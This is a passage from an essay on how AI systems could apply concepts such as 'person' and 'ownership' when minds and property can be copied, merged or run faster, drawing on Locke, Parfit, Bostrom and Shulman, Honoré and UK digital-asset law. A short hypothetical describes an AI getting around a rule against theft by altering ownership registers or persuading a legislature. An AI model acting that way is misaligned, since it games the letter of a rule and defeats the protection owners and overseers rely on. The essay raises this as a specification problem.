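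Engineers who check hardware designs already look for vacuous passes. In an example from *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, a system meets the requirement "every request is eventually followed by a grant" because nobody ever sends a request. In 1997 researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Tools now detect many vacuous passes automatically. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that most software that runs AI agents has nothing equivalent for its hand-written checks.

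A simple safeguard would require P to contain certain known people, such as the programmers, or to have roughly eight billion members. This would catch an empty P, but not a definition that left out a new kind of mind, because nobody has a list of new kinds of minds to check against.

### Too many persons

One view of time seems to imply that there are far too many persons. On this view, a person extends through time as well as space, and what you see at any moment is only a part of them. A life then contains countless shorter stretches, which the philosopher Mark Johnston calls personites. He argues that a personite that ended yesterday is just like a possible person who died yesterday, so if persons have moral status, personites do too.

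Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, illustrates this problem with the case of Mark, who spends a month on a difficult Hungarian course before a summer in Budapest. Many of his personites do the work but end before the trip. It would be wrong to force many people to work for a month so that one man could enjoy his holiday, yet Mark seems to do something similar. According to *Self-Making and Subpeople*, such beings threaten to make any sacrifice for a long-term goal impermissible, which is close to the case in which no act is permissible.

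Johnston concludes that personites don't exist, while Kowalczyk accepts that they do and changes how moral status applies. Johnston's reasoning would imply that one cat contains many cats, because a cat minus its tail is just like a possible cat without one. Kowalczyk therefore suggests that being just like a person doesn't give something moral status if it is part of something larger that already has it. He also offers a version of ethics based on psychological connections between stages of a life. Under this version, Mark's enjoyment in Budapest can make up for his work on the course, because the student and the traveller share memories and intentions.

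Both repairs are reasonable, but Kowalczyk isn't sure that he has found the right restriction. They appeal largely because they allow ordinary prudence and promises. An engineer choosing between definitions would need the same moral judgements, as would an AI choosing by itself.

### People kept their morals when they learned about atoms

The most natural objection is that this has happened before without much harm. People learned that they consist of atoms and went on believing that murder is wrong. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this view with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. When its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, the species could despair because there is "really" no heat, or it could conclude that the moving particles are the heat and go on valuing it. Arbital recommends the second response as a default,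 so that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

Kowalczyk revives a related point from Johnston's earlier work. Most things that matter have microscopic parts that don't seem to matter on their own. Anyone who concluded from this that the whole doesn't matter would soon have to say that nothing matters.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks physics makes the word "person" meaningless. But the five-step argument is only about new cases, where the default settles less. Arbital presents the default as a view about how we should respond, and accepts that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that didn't. It also considers people who had always valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing. When they learn that the two are physically different, the default is to go on valuing both. But Arbital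 allows that the discovery might lead them to feel differently about the two, and then it is less obvious which physical things the old value should apply to.

A similar choice arises with property. In an Arbital example, Alice believes in private property, then realises that her possessions consist of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges gases with the public atmosphere. She could give up on ownership, decide that people can own atoms, or rethink what her feelings about ownership imply, and each choice would be consistent.

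Wei Dai replies that people never really translated their values into physics. They kept the everyday model and added a few rules of thumb about when to consult the scientific one. For example, a surgeon thinks about molecules when choosing an anaesthetic and about a patient when asking for consent. This works well while each body has one mind. Wei Dai doubts that it would still work if many people had unfamiliar kinds of minds, ran as vast numbers of copies, or merged into groups with no clear boundaries, because it would then be hard even to count persons. A loss of religious faith, like the one Pärnpuu describes, isn't much of a precedent either. Wei Dai points out that someone who stops believing in God still sees the world as made up of self, other people and matter.

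### Using the old concept through a translation

Perhaps nobody needs to define "person" in terms of particles. A reader who replied to Wei Dai observed that the world already gives rise to our everyday model, and that we base our value judgements on that model. An agent could use de Blanc's map φ to translate a new state into the old model, then check whether the result is a person there. This should work for any arrangement of particles that people would recognise as a human being, including everyone alive today.

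In a similar discussion, another reader proposed the same construction but withdrew it because the old model sometimes makes no sense, as with teleportation. Someone who thinks of persons as indivisible may believe that a traveller survives teleportation but dies if a machine scans them, destroys them and prints them out elsewhere. In a more detailed physics, these may be the same process. The map has to match that process with one of the two old descriptions, and this choice determines whether the traveller counts as alive or dead. Averaging the two would be no more useful than de Blanc's half-valued cell.

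Recognition also depends heavily on appearances. People may take a lifelike robot for a person and overlook a faceless emulation running on a server. A translation that copied their first reactions would copy these mistakes. To correct them, someone has to decide which facts besides appearance should count.

### Leaving the hard cases open

A rule might be good enough if it is right about the clear cases. Yudkowsky suggests that researchers could first find out how an agent can keep counting ordinary carbon after its model changes, and how it can spot unclear cases like carbon-14 and ask about them.

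Some beings are clearly persons, and others are undecided cases. The agent must not harm the clear persons, and it may do anything that harms neither group. That leaves acts that harm only undecided beings. Permitting these acts treats those beings as things, while forbidding the acts treats them as persons. If the agent asks a human, the human makes the moral decision instead.

This is the most promising objection, because it accepts that the decision is moral and leaves it to people. It depends on U staying small enough for people to answer the questions in time. At present U contains mainly animals and some difficult medical cases. But Bostrom and Shulman consider a world in which most of the population is digital, where undecided cases could outnumber the clear ones. The agent also has to recognise the people it should ask. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that learned that programmers are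 made of carbon atoms and can now find only quantum fields.

### Humans who serve ants

People can't easily give examples of options they can't conceive of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the roles. In seven short memoirs, he imagines humans who do what ants would want according to the ants' own concepts.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish, but don't know what to do when a disease kills the colonies. In the second, they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies because killing anteaters satisfies them. In a later memoir, the humans understand that a fungus causes the disease, but may only take actions that ants can recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the others, which they do, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

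The sixth memoir comes closest to a rights constraint. The humans must never alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred, but may otherwise do as they think best. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants. They can't take any ants along, even if the ants would have liked to spread there, because an ant hill in space would violate the concept.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning, since ants that could understand it would no longer be much like ants. If the Council settled on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, he argues, that choice would reflect the Council's own views more than the ants' concepts.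 The Council's members have to use their own morality to rebind the ants' values.

Conitzer finds no version fully satisfactory, but several fail mainly because the humans help too little, and a rights constraint requires less of them. Someone who only wanted the humans to leave ants alone might accept the sixth memoir, and Conitzer himself concedes that people might settle for some of these outcomes. But "harm" would still need a definition, and ants have no view on whether a trip at nearly the speed of light harms the traveller.

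The analogy also exaggerates the gap in one way, because people already argue about uploads and copies, while ants can't discuss spaceships at all. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers may be imagining an AI much closer to human ability, with proposals that people could understand given effort and help. People could still make many of the rulings themselves with such an AI.

### The language of rights

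Bostrom and Shulman have tried to make some of these rulings in advance. They propose, for example, that freedom of speech, thought and reproduction will need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires can do. They also hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent.

The blogger Zack Davis thought this too conservative. In his view, the list is an attempt to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that doesn't account for the fact that the Declaration's whole ontology won't survive an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI itself. He adds that it probably never described our own world very well either.

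Davis gives the example of a political campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters on social media. The candidate loses, but the AIs keep posting and urge people to fund time travel so that they can still support the candidate. Davis thinks that whether removing these AIs would violate their freedom of speech is the wrong question, even if they have moral status. People dislike being silenced, but they need air much more, because ancestors who didn't mind suffocating left no descendants. For an AI shaped by a billion rounds of training on political advertisements, silence might be more like suffocation. Consent has a similar problem, since whoever designs a mind's motives also determines what it will agree to.

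The criticism is partly unfair, because Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent isn't enough to protect AIs when someone has engineered that consent. But Davis's example shows that a designer could class the AIs as persons, grant them every right on a list made for humans, and still misjudge what harms them most.

Bostrom replied that the list was a working outline from an abandoned book, meant to cover a wide range of possible futures. He guessed that reasoning by analogy works poorly here, but thought deduction from first principles might be at least as prone to error. He hoped that using both would help avoid a fatal mistake. Davis's own example supports him on this point, because it relies on an analogy between training and evolution to explain what silence might be like for a machine.

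## Persons who can be copied, merged or run faster

Even a perfect definition of "person" would not be enough to apply most rights. To run an election, an AI must also determine how many persons there are. To collect a debt, it must identify which person today is the one who borrowed the money. If it can save only some people from a fire, it must determine how much each of them counts. Human beings have one body each, and most people accept that everyone counts equally, so nobody needs to separate these questions.

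Suppose an emulated woman signs a lease on Monday and copies herself that night. On Tuesday, two instances remember signing it. There may now be two persons, or one person running twice, and either way the landlord still needs to know who owes the rent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls the question of how many persons there are the population question, and the question of whether either instance is the woman who signed the persistence question. It notes that many discussions leave it unclear which of the two they are about. Deciding who owes the rent also wouldn't tell a rescuer whether to save both instances or one human neighbour.

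### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly's roughly 139,000 neurons, and researchers used it to build a simplified simulation that predicted which neurons make the fly start feeding when it tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a living brain does.

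Programs that imitate particular people exist. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, describe a chatbot that researchers made, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's consent, by training GPT-3 further on his writings. Even experts found it hard to tell its answers from his. The researchers deleted it after he died, as they had agreed with him. It reproduced how he answered questions but not how his brain worked.

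Copying will probably become a practical problem with AI systems long before it does with uploads. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects that there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds" by the early 2030s. He defines these by outward traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether they are conscious. Even so, he finds it hard to say what to count, because one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred people's virtual friends. He counts a hundred minds in that case. (Which part of such a system the law should treat as the individual is a separate problem.)

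### Locke on persons and responsibility

John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that what makes something the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. An oak that grows from a sapling and loses branches is still the same oak because one life continues through its changing matter. A man remains the same man in the same way, as one living human animal. Locke distinguished the man from the person, which he defined as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places.

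Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning a legal term we use to assign actions to those who must answer for them. In his view, you are the person who performed a past action if your consciousness extends back to it.

If a thief copies himself after a theft, the original and the copy both remember stealing, so both seem guilty by Locke's test. But Locke also held that one thing can't have two beginnings. The copy began running at a different time and on a different machine, which suggests that it is someone new and has stolen nothing. Locke never had to choose between these answers because people couldn't be copied in his time.

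Memory also fails as a test of personal identity in ordinary lives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student pays a library fine. She remembers the fine as a middle-aged lawyer, but by old age she has forgotten it and still remembers her legal career. A pure memory test implies that the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but that the student is not the old woman, which is impossible if "is" means identity. Later theories therefore rely on overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental links, which philosophers call psychological continuity.

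### Parfit's divided man

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, used a case of fission to argue that we care about the wrong thing. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, each with his character and apparently with his memories. There seem to be three possibilities:

- He doesn't survive. But people have survived with half their brains destroyed, so he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit asks how "a double success" could be a failure.
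- He survives as one of the two. But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one rather than the other.
- He survives as both. But if he is identical to each, they must be identical to each other, and they could live at opposite ends of the earth without recognising each other.

Parfit concludes that we should stop asking which of them is the original man, because the man's relation to each successor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. The only difference is that he has this relation to two people instead of one. Regarding this as death would be like thinking that a drug that doubles your remaining years will kill you, except that here the extra years run alongside the others instead of after them.

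Parfit argues that identity is all or nothing, but what matters in survival comes in degrees. He distinguishes connectedness, which requires direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, from continuity, which requires only an unbroken chain of such links. He imagines beings who reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate successors as you are to yourself tomorrow, but after many divisions a descendant may share no memories or plans with its ancestor, even though the two are still continuous.

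Merging can also preserve more or less of each person. The resulting person could remember both earlier lives but could not keep all the traits of both people. In Parfit's example, a Labour voter fuses with a Conservative and becomes a floating voter. He thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and compares choosing a partner for fusion to choosing a spouse.

Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, accepts that identity may not be what matters in survival, but denies that what matters is preserved in fission, where one person splits into two. On her view, preserving it requires a single existence over time. This seems plausible for some of the things people care about. For example, a man who wants to grow old with his wife would not get what he wanted if he were split into two men who each had that wish.

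### Rival accounts of survival

Many people would say instead that you go where your body goes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes but doesn't defend a refined version of this view, on which you survive only if enough of your brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person. Most animalists also think our survival is a purely biological matter. On either view, scanning a woman's brain and running the result on a computer produces someone else. If the scan destroys her, she is dead, even if the emulation has her memories.

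These views would make persistence much easier for an AI to track, since brains and organisms can't be copied as easily as software. But a being might deserve moral recognition without being one of us, as Sauchelli noted about AIs. An AI that had learned animalism could correctly decide that the emulation isn't the dead woman and then wrongly give it no moral recognition.

Defenders of psychological continuity can keep their account of identity by adding the condition that you survive only if nobody else is continuous with you at the same time. On this view, when a mind divides, the original person ceases to exist and two new persons begin. Strangely, you would then survive if surgeons saved half your brain, but not if they saved both halves separately. If copying a brain's state counts as continuity, someone could kill you without touching you, by making a copy. An AI that combined this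 theory with a ban on killing would have to treat making and starting a backup of someone as homicide. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that earlier versions of the condition are inadequate and develops a new one.

The philosopher David Lewis held that both successors existed all along. Before the operation they shared a body and every thought, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This view preserves the logic of identity, but it makes the number of people alive today depend on what someone does tomorrow. If a voter will one day divide into 1,500 people, then all 1,500 are already present when she votes, and no election official could use that count.

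Parfit's approach has an advantage over all of these as a basis for rules that an AI has to follow. The designer can ask what each right protects, and may reach different answers for different rights, without waiting for one theory of identity to settle every case.

### Equal status for copies and emulations

Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles, mainly to keep digital minds from becoming an abused caste. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in the material they run on. Ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Together, the principles would give a perfect emulation of a human, and every copy of it, the same moral status as that human.

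Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. A doctor may give a scarce drug to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more. Bostrom and Shulman also allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies but not that of similar minds with a different origin. This exception limits the protection that the ontogeny principle gives. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest testing such exceptions by asking whether we would accept the same rule for human beings with the same abilities. For example, if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict how fast they did it.

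Both principles apply only to beings with the same conscious experience, and nobody knows how to check that. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, notes that some serious theorists think fundamental particles are conscious, while others doubt that dogs are. He expects people to build AIs that might be persons or might be no more conscious than a toaster.

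One could weight such an AI's claims by the probability that it is a person. At 15%, six robots count as 0.9 of a person and 100 robots count as 15, so a rescuer would save five humans over six robots, but 100 robots over five humans. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory because it makes the robots second-class citizens if they are persons, and can let five people die to save machines if they aren't. He prefers a policy of not building AIs whose status is unclear, but concedes that this could rule out some very valuable technology.

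Equal status also affects some rights much more than others. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. An equal claim to aid would then favour the digital minds, because the same energy would provide 120 months of life instead of one. An equal claim not to be attacked or robbed has no such effect, because leaving a billion minds alone takes no more resources than leaving ten alone.

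### Votes for copies

Suppose a town has 1,000 citizens, and one of them, an emulation called Ada, has 1,500 instances running on election day, including the original. The other 999 citizens have one instance each. The town could give one vote to each instance or one vote to each lineage, meaning an original and everyone copied from it.

| Rule | Votes in total | Ada's copies' share | Weight of each copy's vote |
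|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 2,499 | About 60% | 1 |
| One vote per lineage | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1/1,500 |

Under the first rule, Ada can win every election by running 1,000 instances, enough to outvote the 999 other voters. Anyone who can rent enough computers for a day can therefore decide the town's elections. The others can still vote, but their votes no longer affect the result.

One vote per lineage protects those 999 people but is unfair to the copies. The unfairness hardly matters if Ada made the copies that morning and they all agree. It matters more if they have lived apart for twenty years, some as nurses and others running businesses, and now disagree about taxes as much as any other 1,500 people. If they decide by majority how to cast their single vote, up to 749 of them have no effect on the result. The rule is also easy to evade, because someone who wants reliable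 supporters can train new minds that belong to no existing lineage.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes copies might have to share their own voting power with the copies. Schwitzgebel presents a case that causes problems for this and every other simple rule, in which a being with a humanlike mind can divide and merge at will. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand, who do various jobs, and on Wednesday they recombine into one who remembers all thousand days. On Thursday it divides again, but this time 200 of the thousand lead separate lives and never merge back.

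If each copy gets a full share of votes and benefits, this being could have a thousand votes on Tuesday and one on Wednesday, and it can divide just before an election or a government payout. If all the copies split a single share, the 200 who left are poor and barely represented, and they can escape this only by merging back. Schwitzgebel argues that merging back might resemble a death sentence for someone with a life of their own.

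A waiting period would keep copies made just before an election from voting in it. If only 300 of Ada's copies had been running long enough to qualify, they would have 300 of 1,299 votes, or about 23%. But a patient candidate could make the copies earlier, and the town would have to decide whether to count calendar time or experienced time. A mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed would experience 18,000 years before turning 18 by the calendar, but it would come of age in under a week if the law counted experienced time.

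Limits on copying deal with the problem before any new person exists. The state could issue permits, or require anyone who makes a copy to deposit enough money to support it. This seems fairer than taking votes from the copies, because the burden falls on the person who chose to copy rather than on the copies, who had no say. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such limits would violate reproductive liberty if a state imposed them on humans today. Limits are also hard to enforce without looking inside private computers, which an AI bound to respect property and privacy couldn't simply do. Still, a limit on copying looks like the least bad of these rules, provided that every permitted copy gets a full vote.

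### Punishment and time at 1,000 times human speed

Bostrom and Shulman hold that experienced time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a program run in half the time produces the same amount of experience. Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. A court that sentences such a mind to ten years would then have to specify whether it means calendar years or years as the mind experiences them.

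For a person running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-year sentence measured by the calendar would mean 10,000 years of experience, a far heavier punishment than any human could serve. If the ten years were measured by the person's own experience, the sentence would end in about 3.65 days, and someone who committed a robbery on Monday could serve the full term and meet the victim on Friday.

Whether to measure a sentence in experienced or calendar time depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to make the offender suffer what they deserve, experienced time seems right, and making them experience 10,000 years would be monstrous. If the purpose is to protect the public, calendar time matters, because that is the time the public lives through. A judge might serve both purposes by locking the offender up for ten experienced years and then restricting what they can do for the rest of the ten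 calendar years. Whoever runs the prison's computers would also have to keep the prisoner's speed fixed, because changing it would change the sentence without any court's consent.

The same gap affects ordinary dealings. If a human takes eight hours to consider an offer, the fast mind that made it experiences a wait of about eleven months. A month's notice to leave a server would give a fast tenant 82 years of its own time. Bostrom and Shulman are more worried about the danger to humans. If a digital society had a revolution or a mass confiscation once per century of its own experience, at this speed one would come about every five weeks, and a human who lived to eighty would have to survive about 800 of them.

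Copying makes it unclear whom to punish. If an offender facing a ten-year sentence divides into 1,000 copies after the crime and each serves the full term, the total punishment is a thousand times what the court intended. If the copies share the ten years equally, each serves 3.65 days, so criminals could shorten their sentences by copying themselves. Giving each copy the full sentence removes that loophole and fits Locke's idea that whoever remembers the act as their own must answer for it, but it also punishes 999 minds that began to exist after the crime.

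A copy that separated from the offender on Monday does not descend from the one who committed a theft on Tuesday, however similar the two are. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities, for example in a common reputation. They argue that we already hold a man of sixty responsible for what he did at twenty, and two recent copies may be much more alike than he and his younger self are. But the man of sixty, unlike the copy, descends from the one who did it. Shared responsibility seems reasonable for debts and reputation if the copies agreed to it, and much less so for prison.

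A thief could also save a backup of himself, commit the theft, and arrange for the backup to be started after he deletes himself. The restored thief remembers planning the crime but not committing it, so under Locke's test he is not responsible for the theft. To deter such schemes, a court would have to punish him for the plan.

### Promises and consent made before copying

Parfit thought we could redefine concepts such as promising so that they no longer assume a single continuing person. A "q-promise" (q for "quasi") binds whoever stands in the right psychological relation to the person who made it. Under this definition, a promise can still bind after a person divides, but the definition doesn't settle whether it must be kept once or by each resulting person.

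How a promise binds a person's copies seems to depend on whether she promised to do something or to refrain from it. If Ada promised to paint a neighbour's fence and then made 1,500 copies of herself, the copies together owe the neighbour one painted fence, and any copy can release the others by painting it. If she promised to keep a secret, every copy has to keep it, because otherwise she could break any such promise by copying herself and letting the copy talk.

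Consent is harder, because people can usually withdraw it. Suppose Ada agrees on Monday that a firm may copy her and have one copy do a dangerous job. On Tuesday, the copy given the job refuses. Ada's agreement is good evidence of what the copy wanted when it was made. But if the copy is a person, it has its own claim against being put in danger, and only the copy can waive that claim.

Parfit saw that a person's plans don't become easier to carry out when he divides into two people. A man torn between duty and desire might plan for one successor to do his duty while the other enjoys himself, but the successor assigned to duty inherits the same conflict and may decide differently when the time comes. An AI should therefore ask for each copy's consent again before doing anything serious to it, and expect some to refuse.

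Asking a person again for consent doesn't help if they were engineered to give it, and copying makes that problem much larger. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a single unusually compliant individual could make enough copies of itself to form an enormous exploited underclass, because employers would want workers like that.

Designers also have a case for choosing a digital mind's motives. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may create minds that reliably support the rights of existing humans. Many would object if parents genetically engineered their children to do so. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a child has a natural default that parents could leave alone, while a programmer has to choose some set of motives. They add that an engineered wish might conflict with a child's other desires, whereas a digital mind could be more unified. But having to choose some motives doesn't make every choice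 acceptable, and a mind without inner conflict would also never complain of mistreatment.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could observe the effects of changes to that mind and then approve or veto them. This would prevent the changed mind from simply endorsing itself. But it also gives an older version authority over a newer one, which would let it block changes that the person had good reason to make.

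### Deleting one of two identical copies

Two instances of Ada are running, alike in every respect, and someone deletes one. Whether this wrongs anybody depends on what killing takes away.

In Parfit's best-known story, a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. The usual machine destroys the original, but a new model leaves him alive with a damaged heart and a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to love his wife, raise his children and finish his book. Most people would find little comfort in these promises, but Parfit maintains that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because nearly everything he cares about will continue.

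The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky takes a similar view further in *What counts as death?*. He thinks that a new person replaces him at every moment, and that he cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends. He wouldn't mind if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere. He thinks death would be bad for him mainly because it would end his projects and relationships. On this view, deleting one of two identical Adas does her almost no harm, since the other will continue her projects and relationships.

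Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, even if the experiences are exactly alike. If they are right, deleting one instance destroys all the experience it would have had, even if an identical one keeps running. Someone who thinks each running instance is a separate individual would count the deletion as the death of one of two people.

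On nearly every view, deleting a copy is worse once the copies have diverged. An hour after copying, each has memories that the other lacks, and after a year they may have different friends and plans. On Parfit's account, the loss grows gradually, and there is no moment at which a spare copy becomes a person. The loss grows faster for a faster mind, since a copy that runs at 1,000 times human speed for one hour gains about six weeks of experience that the other copy lacks.

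Deleting a short-lived copy can look like forgetting. Suppose Ada takes a drug, works for an hour and loses all memory of that hour. Or suppose she pauses herself while a copy works for the hour, and someone then deletes the copy. Both cases leave one Ada who remembers nothing of an hour that someone lived through. The first is amnesia, and it is hard to say why the second should count as killing. The clearest difference is that the copy may not want to be deleted. It can understand that it is about to end, and knowing that another Ada will wake up may comfort it no more than the replica on Mars comforts the dying traveller.

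A rule that allowed deletion whenever an identical copy remains would also be dangerous in practice. If only two instances of Ada were left, two AIs could each confirm that both were running and then delete a different one at the same moment. Ada would be gone even though both AIs had obeyed the rule. It is safer to forbid deleting any running instance without its consent, and to let an AI that has to stop an instance pause and store it. Storage keeps a mistake reversible, but stored copies would accumulate, and each might have a claim to run again.

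## Ownership when things and owners can be copied

Two new bicycles of the same model lean against a rack. One belongs to Maya and the other to a stranger. If Maya sends an AI to fetch hers, it might not be able to identify the right one from physical measurements alone, however detailed.

Most theories of what makes something a person look mainly at the thing itself, at its body, brain or program, so a detailed scan gives an AI some relevant evidence. A scan of Maya's bicycle doesn't show that she owns it, because her ownership depends on facts outside the bicycle. She bought it in April from a shop that owned it, and she has a receipt and perhaps a frame number in a register. Other people accept that it is hers, so the police will help her get it back. These facts don't always occur together. A thief with a forged receipt has both the bicycle and the paperwork, but it still belongs to Maya.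 Yet in many countries a squatter who occupies land openly for long enough becomes its owner, despite having started as a trespasser. A revolutionary government can also end every landlord's title overnight without any physical change to the land.

To translate ownership, an AI with an unfamiliar world model therefore has to translate the bicycle together with the shop's accounts and what many people remember and expect. It can't translate one object at a time, as it might with "diamond". It may still succeed, because ownership affects many records and how people act. A model that predicts how Maya, the shop and the police will treat the bicycle probably contains something that corresponds to her owning it.

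But because ownership depends on records and acceptance, an AI could get around a rule against theft by changing who owns what. An AI can't stop someone being a moral person by editing a file, but it might be able to end Maya's ownership by altering the register or persuading a legislature to abolish private ownership of bicycles. It could then take the bicycle without taking anything that belongs to her. The rule would have to protect the facts that ownership rests on, as well as the things people own. Owners and legislatures change those facts legitimately every day, so the AI would also have to distinguish ordinary sales and reforms from ones it had engineered.

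### Honoré's eleven incidents

In his 1961 essay *Ownership*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed what a full owner ordinarily has in a mature legal system. He found eleven "incidents", and two of them, the duty to prevent harm and the liability to execution, are burdens. If other people can copy the thing perfectly, as they can a computer file, most of the incidents change:

| Incident | What it means | If others can copy the thing |
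|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Exclusive control | The owner controls only one copy |
| Right to use | Personal use and enjoyment | No change |
| Right to manage | Deciding who else may use it, and how | Copiers decide for their own copies |
| Right to the income | Keeping rent or fees | Copiers can undercut the owner |
| Right to the capital | Selling, using up or destroying it | The owner can't sell or destroy the only one |
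| Right to security | Protection against losing it to expropriation | Its value can vanish while the owner still has it |
| Transmissibility | Passing it on to heirs | Heirs share it with the copiers |
| Absence of term | No date on which ownership ends | No change |
| Duty to prevent harm | Not using it, or letting others use it, to harm people | The owner can't stop harmful use of other copies |
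| Liability to execution | Creditors can take it for unpaid debts | The debtor may keep a copy |
| Residuary character | Rights the owner lent out come back | The borrower may return it and keep a copy |

Honoré didn't think an owner needs all eleven incidents of ownership. A woman who has let her house for ten years can't live in it, but she still owns it, and her full rights return when the lease ends. Rights lost through copying seldom return, because nobody can be sure they have found every copy.

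### Files and tokens

If someone steals Maya's bicycle, she no longer has it, but if someone copies her photographs, she still has them. If a rule against taking forbids only depriving the owner, an AI could copy everyone's letters and designs without breaking it. If the rule forbids acquiring a copy without permission, an AI breaks it by remembering a poster it passed in the street.

English lawyers met a related problem with cryptocurrency. They traditionally sorted personal property into "things in possession", which are physical objects, and "things in action", which are rights that people enforce in court, such as debts. Crypto-tokens fit neither category. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in June 2023 that such tokens could still be property and recommended legislation to confirm it, according to the commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has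 received Royal Assent*. The UK Parliament then passed the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), which has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025. Under its main provision, a thing, digital or otherwise, "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it falls into neither traditional category.

Parliament removed one reason for denying that something is property, but it did not declare that tokens are property. As the Law Commission explains, it left the courts to work out the limits of the third category. The classical-atom agent couldn't leave a category open like this when it met quantum physics, because its list of kinds was fixed. The Act came two and a half years after the commission's report, and an AI that met new kinds of asset every week couldn't wait that long each time. But it could adopt the same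 default. If a thing fits none of the AI's categories of property, the AI shouldn't conclude that nobody owns it.

The Act does much less for ordinary data. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the features English law has traditionally used to identify property, including exclusive control and "rivalrousness", meaning that one person's use of a thing interferes with another's. Tokens are designed to have both. Anyone can copy the public ledger that records a token, but only someone with the secret key can spend it, and nobody can spend it twice. The key itself is just data, so a thief who copies it has not yet deprived the owner of anything, but can now spend her tokens.

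A model's weights are also data, so a spy can copy them and leave the company still able to use the model. But the company loses exclusivity and can charge much less. Laws on copyright, trade secrets and hacking cover parts of this loss, but an AI that knew only a rule against taking property would have to guess whether the rule applied to copying.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers put questions to a powerful "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" model on its answers, without copying the teacher's weights. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about the practice for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, which NDTV carried in November 2026. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled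 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

When a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, it is hard to say whether anybody takes anything. The original model's weights never leave its owner's computers, and the owner can go on selling access as before. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers use it in many countries. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models through their terms of service, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while property rights hold against everyone. If a customer posts 5,000 answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the customer may have broken the terms, but the stranger isn't bound by them.

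The training process doesn't settle the matter either. Training adjusts a student model's weights to make certain sentences more likely, and it does this in the same way whether the sentences come from a rival's model, a library book or a teacher model whose owner gave permission. Distillation also preserves selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, so anyone who regards it as copying has to decide how much of the teacher must reappear in the student.

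Governments also disagree. At a meeting in July, according to NDTV, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft. Both sides accepted the rule against theft but differed about what it covers. An AI that learned the concept of theft from human usage would also learn this disagreement.

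### A house, a debt and two owners

Copying an owner raises a different question, because the property stays the same while more people have a claim to it. Suppose Ada, the emulated woman from the earlier examples, owns a £300,000 house, which she rents out, and owes a bank £120,000, so her net worth is £180,000. She then copies herself once, and both instances remember buying the house and borrowing the money.

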